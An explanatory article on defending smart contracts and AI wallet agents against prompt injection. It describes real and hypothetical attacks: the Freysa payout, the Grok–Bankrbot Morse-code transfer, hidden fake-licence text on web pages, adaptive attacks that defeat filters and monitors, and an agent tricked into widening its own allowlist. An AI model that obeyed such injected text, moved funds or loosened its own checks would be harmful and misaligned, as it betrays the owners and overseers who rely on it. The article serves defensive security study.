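# Defending smart contracts against prompt injection: advisory models, deterministic checks and fail-closed design

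## What happens when a language model is connected to a smart contract?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to its code. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, with no central operator who could correct an entry. A language model is a program that continues text, and developers now use such models to read material that ordinary code handles badly, such as claim letters, news pages or the terms of a deal. When developers connect a model to a smart contract, the text the model reads can influence a payment, so anyone who can write part of that text can try to influence the payment in their favour. Text written for this purpose is called a prompt injection. Many proposed defences accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and try to prevent a fooled model from moving the money.

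### Contracts, keys and finality

Ethereum is a large public blockchain built for smart contracts, and its *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a contract to a vending machine. The machine releases the chosen product only if the buyer pays the price, and nobody has to interpret the request. A contract might hold savings for a child until a certain date and block any withdrawal before then. The same circumstances always produce the same result, and nobody can change the code after its creation.

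A smart contract runs only when someone sends a transaction, which is a signed instruction from an account. According to Ethereum's guide *Transactions*, it carries a recipient, an amount, a signature and an optional data field. When the recipient is a contract, the data field specifies which function to run and with what arguments. For a token payment, the field holds four bytes that identify the transfer function, followed by the payee's address and the sum, each padded to 32 bytes. Few people can read such a string, and the common practice of approving one without understanding it is called "blind signing". A model that composes transactions therefore has very little room for error, because changing the address bytes sends an ordinary-looking payment to a stranger.

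The signature comes from a signing key, the secret that authorises transactions from an account. The network checks that the signature matches the account but cannot check who or what decided to sign. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, contrasts signing keys with the credentials that web services issue, which usually grant limited permissions. A signing key is a bearer asset, so whoever has it controls what the account holds. A smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract, can limit that control by enforcing rules on its own transactions, such as a spending limit set by the owner. *Account abstraction*, another Ethereum guide, describes two ways to provide such wallets, upgrading ordinary accounts and using a second transaction system that runs alongside the main one.

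A contract can also cancel a transaction partway through. In Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, a "require" statement tests a condition. If the condition fails, the program throws an exception that undoes all changes in the current call and its sub-calls, according to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*. The exception normally passes up to the outermost call and reverts the whole transaction, including payments and changes to records, although the sender still pays the fee for the computation. However, certain low-level calls return "false" on failure instead of passing the exception upward, and a contract that ignores the "false" continues running.

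A transaction can revert only while it is executing. If it succeeds, a validator (one of the computers that assemble and check blocks of transactions) includes it in a block, which later becomes "finalized". Changing a finalized block would take an attack on the whole network, which would cost many billions of dollars according to *Transactions*. An executed transfer is therefore normally final. No bank can reverse it, though the payee may choose to send the money back, or the contract's programmers may have written a refund function in advance.

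In *Smart Contract Bug Results in $31 Million Loss*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) discussed a hacker who traded a token against itself, so that one price update overwrote another and the token's price shot up. The hacker then exchanged it for $31 million of other tokens. The code was the final authority and the victims had no recourse. Schneier thought this was reason enough never to use smart contracts for anything important. The attack didn't involve a language model, but people could be left without recourse in the same way if a contract acted on a model's mistake.

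A smart contract cannot look up outside facts itself, because thousands of computers run the same code and must all arrive at the same state. If a contract fetched an exchange rate from a website, one computer might get 3 and another 7, and the computers would no longer agree. An oracle is a service that supplies outside facts to a smart contract by writing them onto the chain, where every computer reads the same stored value. Ethereum's guide *Oracles* describes the usual sequence, in which the contract emits a log entry with its request, a program off the chain picks up the entry and fetches the answer, and that program sends the answer back in a transaction. One standard use is crop insurance that pays out after certain weather.

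The answer in that sequence could be a model's opinion of a letter rather than a measurement. Oracles can provide proof that a value came from the stated source and was not altered on the way. That proof remains valid even if the source is a model that an attacker has persuaded to give a wrong answer.

### One stream of text

Programmers have faced a version of this problem before. Many websites once built database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a language for querying databases, so a visitor who typed SQL into the form could run their own commands. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

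No such cure exists for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It receives the developer's instructions and the document to be judged as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words a model works with), and predicts each next token from everything so far. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the document that looks like an instruction.

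In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model himself, for example in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, he puts his text in material that the model reads for a task. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the system and only has to write something that it will read. A claimant who sends a letter to an insurer is in the same position.

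Developers can make injection harder by training a model to prioritize its instructions over anything instruction-like in the data, marking the data as data, or running a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data. He is especially wary of filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is one by nature, and a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place for a model.

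He claims that prompt injection may never go away entirely. He bases this on how the models work, so a low success rate in some test would not refute it. We also can't infer from his claim how often injection succeeds against today's models.

### Where the model sits

The most familiar arrangement is the wallet agent, a language model with tools that propose or send transactions from a wallet. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, open with an event from the summer of 2024, when the exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents with access to wallets. How much such an agent can do by itself varies enormously. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish four levels:

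- Level 0: the agent recommends and people take every action.
- Level 1: it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions.
- Level 2: it acts alone across a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic review.
- Level 3: people set goals and constraints and approve no individual transaction.

They cite OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model controls the private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Injection is possible at every level, but at level 0 a person still has to accept the bad recommendation, a check that level 3 lacks.

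In a second arrangement, an off-chain service gives the model a question and some documents, converts its answer into a number or a yes or no, and delivers that value to a contract as an oracle would. The model has no access to a wallet; the contract holds the money and makes the payments. The contract receives only the value, so its code cannot detect anything odd in the documents that produced it.

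The blockchain's own validators can also run the model. This doesn't work on an ordinary blockchain, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and the validators would fail to agree. GenLayer is a blockchain designed for this purpose. Its validators run models for programs called Intelligent Contracts and vote on the results. GenLayer's developer documentation, *Prompt Injection*, still treats injection as a risk and tells developers to restrict user inputs and model outputs, and to add human review for critical decisions. It also recommends writing as much of the prompt as possible into the contract's code. This leaves attackers less of the prompt to control, but if the code is public, they can study the prompt and practice attacks against it.

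Finally, a model can act as adjudicator. On Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents that trade with one another, two agents agree on terms and the payment goes into escrow. An "evaluator agent" then judges whether the work meets the terms, and its verdict releases the funds or returns them. Mao and colleagues note that this makes trade possible where quality is a matter of judgement, but that a compromised evaluator is a new attack vector. A proposed Ethereum standard from March 2026, ERC-8183, gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Its proposers were responding to trades between agents that had no escrow or verification. They put the total at over $3 million, but that figure is unaudited. In adjudication, the people who supply the evidence also gain from the verdict, which need not be true of the other arrangements.

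### What the model reads

Untrusted text means anything the model reads that an attacker could have written. This includes claim letters, web pages and data on the blockchain. Blockchain data is easier to overlook because people associate a blockchain with reliability. The chain shows that an entry has not changed since somebody wrote it, but anyone who pays the fee can write one. For example, the creator of a token picks its name and can make it a sentence addressed to a model.

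munamwasi, jubos and masterfung, in *Prompt Injection Defenses*, a guide in the security frameworks of the Security Alliance, accordingly class on-chain data as untrusted input for wallet agents, for contract tooling and for governance assistants. A governance assistant helps members of a DAO, an organisation that takes decisions by on-chain vote, to digest proposals, and the proposals are text by whoever wants the vote to go a certain way. A student project at Kennesaw State University, *Imperceptible Attacks in LLM-aided NFT Transactions via Blockchain Semantic Poisoning*, concerns the descriptions attached to NFTs (tokens that each stand for a unique item), along with event logs, the messages that contracts emit as they run. Its starting point is that auditors examine contract code extensively while the data around the code gets much less attention.

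Tools are another channel for prompt injection. An agent often reaches prices, exchanges and contracts through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, and whatever a tool returns is added to the rest of the model's input. Algithami points out that a tool's description, which the model reads to learn how to use the tool, could also manipulate the agent.

| Arrangement | What the model's output becomes | Text an attacker could have written |
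|---|---|---|
| Wallet agent | A proposed or signed transaction | Token names, event logs, governance posts, web pages, tool outputs and descriptions |
| Off-chain service | A value that a contract acts on | Claim letters, linked web pages, request data in event logs |
| Model run by validators | A result in the contract's state | User inputs, web pages, other contracts' data |
| Adjudicator | A release or return of escrowed money | The delivered work, statements and evidence from both sides |

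### Assume the attacker writes the output

It is safer to assume that an attacker may control everything the model outputs, and ask what the system still guarantees, than to design around how often known attacks fool the model. David C reasons similarly about models with tools, treating the possible damage as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The quantity to work with is then the worst-case loss, which is the most an attacker could take by choosing the model's output freely.

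Assuming that models resist no attacks is pessimistic, since they do resist many, and it makes the system less convenient and perhaps rules out some useful features. But when transfers can't be reversed, one mistake is enough to cause a permanent loss, and an attacker whose first letter fails can write another. The assumption also covers failures without an attacker, such as a model misreading an honest letter.

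This analysis covers only an attacker who controls the model's output, not one who has the signing keys or can rewrite the contract. A low worst-case loss also does not make a system good, since a contract that never pays anybody has a worst-case loss of zero. An attacker could use the model to refuse honest claims, which would earn him nothing but still harm the people the contract is for.

### An insurer with $100,000

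A hypothetical insurer keeps $100,000 in a smart contract and owes a customer up to $500 when an airline cancels their flight. Customers write claim letters in their own words, and a language model reads them.

Juels and Moroney (2024) described a precursor to this case in *AI Safety for Smart Contracts Is AI Safety for the World*, an essay CoinDesk published in April 2024. They imagined a concert promoter, Alice, who sells tickets through a smart contract with a language model inside. She offers refunds for major weather or airline trouble, and customers apply in plain language with links to evidence. One applicant mentions a strike at his local airport and inserts an order, in capitals, for the model to obey him and send $10,000. In a second version without an attacker, the vendor updates the model and it starts to reject valid refunds or grant invalid ones without Alice's knowledge.

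Juels and Moroney wanted to authenticate the model, so that users know exactly which one they are dealing with; the users, through credentials or payments; and the inputs. To authenticate the inputs, Alice might accept only links to trustworthy weather and airline sites instead of free text. This would exclude anything written by the applicant, including explanations that an honest customer needed to give.

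The invented insurer keeps the letters, and its simplest version has no defences. An off-chain service pastes each letter beneath the insurer's instructions and sends the whole text to the model. It takes a payee and an amount from the reply, then signs a transaction with its own key, and the contract pays. Suppose a letter includes a paragraph telling the model to approve $100,000 for the writer's address, and the model complies. The service signs the transaction as usual, and because the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, the transaction does not revert. Once the block is final, the writer has $100,000, which is 200 times the most the contract owes for a cancelled flight.

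## How have attackers moved money through a model, and do current models still fall for it?

The insurer is invented, but attackers have taken real money in similar ways. In the best-documented case, the owners had invited the public to try to take it.

### A game with a $47,000 prize

Freysa was a language model that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Its developers launched it as a game on 22 November 2024. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever got it to release the pot kept the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. In all, 195 people sent 482 messages, and the last message won its sender $47,316.

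One player posed as a security auditor. Another argued that paying out would build trust between humans and machines. The winning message, from a player using the name p0pular.eth, imitated the start of a new session with administrator access. Without disputing the rule, it told the model that its function for approving transfers handled incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function to accept the donation, and the function paid out the whole balance. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* puts that balance at 13.19 ETH (Ethereum's own currency).

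This was a direct injection. The model could release all the money with a single function call, and no code outside the model compared that call with the donation the model was supposed to accept. The ban on paying out existed only in the prompt, so it worked only as long as the model applied it to the right function. p0pular.eth left the ban in place and gave the model a false description of what the function did.

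We can't infer from Freysa how well a serious operator would guard its funds, because the organisers wanted someone to win eventually. The model rejected 481 of 482 messages, so the attackers' success rate was about 0.2%, but that one success emptied the pot. By then each message cost $444, as the software developer Willison (2024) noted in *0xfreysa/agent*, so anyone who put their chances above 1% had a reason to pay. Willison, who is usually sceptical of such contests when the prompt is secret, also pointed out that Freysa's prompt and source code were public.

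### A chatbot's reply becomes a payment order

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which users of the social network X can tag in a post to get a public answer. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency for people who send instructions in ordinary language to its bot, Bankrbot. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok has an X account, so it got a wallet too.

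On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens, then worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the transaction record. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. That reply contained a payment request in plain English and tagged Bankrbot, which treated it as an order and made the transfer.

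The Morse post has since been deleted, so its exact wording is unknown. Bankr gave wider transfer powers to wallets that held a membership token, and accounts differ on how Grok's wallet got one. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the wallet a token, whereas CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found one already there.

Grok had no payment tool. It decoded a Morse code puzzle for a stranger, an ordinary task for a chatbot. The danger came from Bankr's rule that a post from an account counts as an instruction from the wallet's owner. That rule is reasonable for a person's account but fails for a bot that repeats what strangers give it, because the account name no longer shows who chose the words. A filter that looked for suspicious English in the attacker's post would have missed the instruction because it was in Morse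 code.

Bankr had already faced this problem in March 2025, when, as Bankless recounts, a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ETH in trading fees. Bankr then announced that it would no longer respond to Grok. According to Bankr's co-founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded block on Grok's replies, but the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. The block was a deterministic check, a rule that code applies the same way every time without a model. An automated test that posted an order from Grok's account and expected a refusal would have revealed the missing block before release.

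0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the other 20%. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes that the return was amicable, telling BeInCrypto that the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Either way, the recovery depended on finding the attacker and getting him to cooperate, and no part of the system could have forced the tokens back.

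Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok and pointed to optional controls, such as a switch that stops the bot acting on X replies. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation also describes allowlists, which restrict payments to listed recipients. But somebody has to switch on an optional control, and Bankr says nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. The default settings are probably the only ones that matter for a wallet that a service creates automatically.

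### Fourteen wallets and an uncertain cause

Two weeks later Bankr had a second loss. On 19 May it posted that an attacker had accessed 14 Bankr wallets, and that it had temporarily locked things down and would reimburse all lost funds. The post didn't include the cause or the total loss. On 20 May The Merkle put the losses at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* described the total as unconfirmed and reported that some users claimed to have lost up to $150,000 from a single wallet.

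Yu Xian, co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the theft to the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, which would make it a repeat of the 4 May incident. He also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. But his post credited the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot. That reply is weak evidence because Bankrbot's text comes from a language model, which can produce a fluent account of an incident without access to the facts. The Merkle adds that the attacker hid commands in Morse code, which closely resembles the earlier incident.

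Other details fit stolen keys better. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the Ether in his wallet but saw no sign that anyone had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a fresh seed phrase (the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys) on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. That advice makes sense if the attacker has the keys, but it would do little against someone who can prompt Bankrbot to make a transfer.

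The second Bankr loss is only a possible case of prompt injection. The distinction matters for defence because a thief with a signing key can bypass the model and every rule the service applies to the model's output.

### A three-dollar licence fee

These incidents show what happens when an injection succeeds, but they give little evidence of how often today's models obey one. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* offers some evidence from an attack its researchers found on the open web in 2026. The attackers built a website that posed as documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, and gave instructions for sending about 0.0012 ETH to the attackers' wallet. The attackers placed the text far off the left edge of the screen, where software reading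 the page would find it but people would not. They also repeated the offer in the structured data that search engines use to interpret a page.

Zscaler's team built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. They told the agent to help developers with coding problems and let it choose its own tools. Of the 26 language models they tested in it, four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The attackers' wallet had received payments on the real blockchain, but those were for larger sums, so they aren't evidence that the $3 trick had worked on anyone.

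About 15% of the models paid, but this doesn't mean that an attacker has a 15% chance of fooling any one of them, because Zscaler gives one verdict per model instead of a rate over repeated runs. Every model was also tested on the same page, so the 22 that didn't pay had resisted only one attacker's first attempt.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attackers chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people typically give their agents. A limit still restricts the loss from any one wallet, but it doesn't block a small payment for a fake licence, and an attacker could collect $3 from each of thousands of agents without exceeding any of their limits.

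In a second test, the team used a fake site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. The mistakes therefore depended on what else the model read, which an operator can partly control by supplying trusted references.

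### Six thousand emails and no leak

The most encouraging public result comes from a contest in which the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an assistant an email address and a file of secrets, then invited strangers to extract the secrets by writing to it. The assistant ran on OpenClaw with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its fifteen-line security prompt included instructions never to reveal the file and never to run commands because of an email. Willison (2026) reported in June, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, that nobody had obtained the secrets after about 6,000 attempts.

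The senders tried fake emergencies, compliance audits, several languages and a message from the assistant's future self. Irarrázaval's own account from February, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (fernandoi, 2026), covers the first 4,000 emails. Blunt orders to ignore the instructions failed immediately. Fake support tickets and impersonated authorities came closer but also failed.

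He acknowledges the test's limits. Most of the attacks were single emails, and he thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began skipping emails as probable injections, and he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An attacker would not face this suspicion from an ordinary assistant that had not already received hundreds of attacks.

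Even taken at face value, the result leaves room for a successful attack. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 6,000 emails that is 0.05%, which would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding within 1,400 attempts. This estimate also applies only if future attackers resemble the people who joined the contest, and a skilled thief might not.

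The assistant had an easier task than the insurer's model in one important way. No honest sender needed the secret, so the assistant could correctly refuse every request. The insurer has to pay honest customers, so its model must approve some letters. An attacker can therefore imitate a deserving customer without asking for anything that looks forbidden.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In the card for Opus 4.6, the model in the email contest, the rates vary widely by setting. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards reduced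 the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Later models do much better. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic, the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes also built a broader test, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark that had become too easy for Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for the older benchmark at three numbers of attempts.

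| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | TechFeed |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |

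Only the last two rows use the same test, so the table can't show a steady trend from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. It does show that retries help attackers. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. Against Opus 5, it rose from 0.2% to 2.0% after fifteen attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, presumably because the model resists some kinds of attack persistently, so an attacker who fails repeatedly may never succeed.

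Buyers can't easily compare these numbers across companies. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single injection score. The score was based on known attacks against connectors (links between the model and outside services), and the card gave no figure for repeated attempts. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### Attackers who study the defence

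Attack success rates depend on the attacks used as much as on the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or with weak automated search.

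The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed attack text, scored how close it came to the goal, and used the promising versions to write the next ones. In one attack, a language model altered the best candidates, while in another the attacking model learned from its scores. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in an online competition. Most of the 12 defences concerned prompt injection, but some were meant to stop jailbreaks, where users try to get harmful material out of a model.

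Warning prompts were among the weakest defenses. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks with tools, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompts and without them. This makes it harder to credit Irarrázaval's fifteen lines for his result. He did not test a weaker model or remove the prompt, and he suspects that the model was the main reason.

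Training a model to ignore injections did not reliably stop them either. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks and 96% under adaptive search. Filters, separate models that flag suspicious text, did slightly better. Adaptive search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Filters have particular trouble with text that looks like routine office business. One successful injection presented deleting a file as a company rule for logging calendar changes.

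Two other defences relied on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The more successful attack added a line telling the model to act normally whenever its task was only to summarise.

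Like Freysa's winning message and the fake licence, many of these attacks present the harmful action as a normal step in the user's task, so the model can do what the attacker wants without abandoning that task. Training a model to spot injected instructions may not help much when the attacker supplies a false fact instead.

The 90% figures may not apply to today's models. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and did not try to measure the resources each break required. When attacking a filter, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas a claimant would learn only whether the money arrived. However, the human players also had limited feedback, and as a group they beat every scenario in a subset where the automated search beat 69%. The models tested were also older than Opus 5, and a laboratory can train its own model far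 more thoroughly than an academic group can.

It is not known whether an attack of this strength would break Opus 5. The newer Gray Swan figures come from a large, varied set of 1,130 general-purpose attacks, so they don't measure how the model holds up against an attacker who keeps revising his text against one system. Researchers were still breaking AI agents shortly before Opus 5 came out. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on 20 July that four research teams had done so in ten days, by routes that ranged from Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to poisoned memory.

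### What a better model is worth

Model resistance does have some value. Most of the 26 models Zscaler tested ignored a trap that criminals had put on the live web. Thousands of amateurs attacked Opus 4.6 and failed, and Willison, who has written about injection for years, thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder. Even Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited component, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. An operator who chooses a strong model over a weak one will probably suffer fewer thefts and honest mistakes.

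For small sums this may be enough. Card companies tolerate some fraud because the losses are small compared with their business. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that can spend $20 a week, if only one attack in 10,000 succeeds.

That reasoning fails when one successful attack can take everything. A card company can often reverse a payment and block the card, but an executed blockchain transfer is normally final. An attacker can also practise on the same model through its public interface and send only the text that worked, so the operator's records would show a single attempt. If many wallets use that model, the same text may work on all of them until somebody notices. Willison praises the email result but still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

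If the insurer switched to Opus 5, far fewer hostile letters would succeed. But the service would still sign for whatever payee and amount the model returned. Letters cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could keep sending them, and the first to succeed would still bring in $100,000.

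## What does it take for a model to be only an advisor?

Making the model more resistant to prompt injection reduces the chance of a theft from the insurer, but not the amount that could be stolen. To reduce that amount, the insurer has to take away the model's power to pay. An advisory model can propose actions but cannot execute them by itself. Many products call their model an assistant or a co-pilot, but we can learn little about its security from the name. A model is only an advisor if every route from its output to the money passes through a check that it cannot alter or avoid.

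### From text to transfer

With an advisory model, a claim letter becomes a payment in five steps:

1. The model reads the letter together with the insurer's instructions.
2. It emits a proposal, such as a claim number and an amount.
3. Ordinary code checks the proposal against the insurer's rules, using records that the letter's writer cannot edit.
4. If the proposal passes, a separate signer builds the transaction and signs it.
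5. The smart contract confirms that the transaction came from the signer's account, and pays.

The separation depends on who can do what.

| Component | Holds the signing key | Can change the rules | Can call the contract's payment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No | No |
| Checking code | No | No | No |
| Signer | Yes | No | Yes, for proposals that passed |
| Owner, with a separate login or key | No | Yes | No |

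The code has to check the same transaction that the signer signs. Mao and colleagues warn that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and then get the encoding or the units wrong. If the model composed the transaction bytes and the code checked only a description of them, the insurer could approve one payment and sign another.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes an especially strict version. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator registers a hash (a short fingerprint) of the document to be signed. The signing software rejects any document with a different hash, so nothing the agent reads can get a different document signed. This requires the operator to know in advance exactly what to sign, so it doesn't work for an insurer that is still waiting for letters.

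### Shortcuts around the check

A model is no longer only an advisor if it has even one way to act without passing the checks. The most obvious way is access to the signing key. If the key is in a file that the model's tools can open, an injected instruction can make the model sign a transaction directly or send the key to the attacker. Alqithami therefore advises operators never to keep a long-lived key in the agent's memory or file system. Other credentials can also let the model bypass the checks. A wallet agent might have no access to its signing key but still have a password to the owner's exchange account that someone forgot to remove. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a layer of software between an agent and its tools, and acknowledges that the protection is incomplete if the agent keeps credentials or file access outside that layer.

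A model that can edit the rules limiting it can get around them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that could modify its own settings file. The attack used injected text to make Amp add malicious commands to its allowlist, which let them run automatically. To prevent this kind of attack, *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

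The meaning of a rule can also change without anyone editing it. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes how researchers at the security firm Noma bought an expired domain for about five dollars. The domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, and the researchers got a Salesforce agent to send customer data to it.

Sometimes the check exists but the system can pay without it. Some wallets split the signing key into shares, so that a certain number of holders must cooperate to sign. Suppose an agent, its owner's phone and a policy service each hold a share. If every signature needs the policy service, its refusal blocks the payment. If any two holders can sign, the agent and the phone can sign despite the refusal, and Alqithami points out that the policy is then merely advisory. The model is then helping to make the decision, not just advising on it.

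The model may also perform the check itself. The broker tastytrade lets AI agents place options orders and requires a token from a trial run before each one. But the same agent requests the token and redeems it within 60 seconds. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) observes that the token therefore confirms only that the agent's two calls are consistent. An agent under an attacker's influence can easily submit the same bad order both times.

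### The model as an untrusted component

Christodorescu and colleagues give the general argument for this separation. Their position paper, first posted in May 2026, borrows a concept from older work on computer security, the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for a system's guarantees to hold. Engineers try to keep this set small and specify each part precisely. A language model has no such specification. Nobody can list which actions it will allow after which inputs, so nobody can prove that it will enforce a policy. The paper concludes that designers should treat the model as untrusted and leave enforcement to a reference monitor, a component that approves or denies every request under a fixed policy.

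As evidence, the paper analyses eleven attacks on real agents, including the one on Amp, and names the security principles that each violated. The analysis shows that old principles describe the new failures well. It is weaker evidence that the remedies would work, because the researchers did not build the defences and repeat the attacks against them. They also say that several remedies depend on unsolved problems, such as writing a suitably narrow policy for each task.

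Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on a sufficiently robust model in place of these safeguards. They say "100% robustness" is hard even to define, since the model would have to judge what the user really wanted in every case. They add that models are non-deterministic and that small changes in the input can produce very different behaviour. The sensitivity to input matters most here, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same letter could still be fooled by that letter every time.

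The objection about autonomy is harder to answer, because people want agents that can deal with situations nobody planned for. A strict ban on following instructions found in outside text would prevent an agent from learning to use an unfamiliar exchange by reading its documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that such a ban may be too restrictive for many tasks. They also accept that even an expert cannot anticipate every action of a general agent, and that terms like "sensitive" and "harmful" are hard to express in formal rules. O'Reilly's article similarly concedes that fixed permissions suit a specialised agent but not one that summarises a file, runs code and queries company data in the same session.

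These difficulties are smaller for payments than for general computer use, because code can compare a payment's payee, currency and amount with a record. The insurer makes only one kind of payment and loses little by forbidding all others. A wallet agent that trades through unfamiliar contracts would lose much more under such a rule, so its owner has to decide how much freedom is worth the risk. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the aim as the "maximum safely delegable economic action". Applying that idea requires a measure of what the owner could lose.

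### Measuring what the model controls

Let A be the set of model outputs that the rest of the system would accept, and let L(o) be the loss if the system acts on output o. The worst-case loss is

W = max L(o), over all o in A.

The formula contains no probabilities because the attacker can choose the model's output. *AgentCrypt* (2025) uses a similar assumption to analyse agents that answer questions from private databases. Its adversary has complete control over the model's output but none over the deterministic checks, so any guarantee must come from the checks.

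This calculation is necessary even when the average error rate is low. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) supposes that an adversary makes a fraction α of all requests and gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, causing a loss of at least λ each time. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is hostile and 10% of hostile letters succeed. If each success costs $100,000, the expected loss is $10 per letter while the balance lasts. If the checks limit the loss from each success to $500, the expected loss falls to five cents per letter, even though the model and the attackers are the same.

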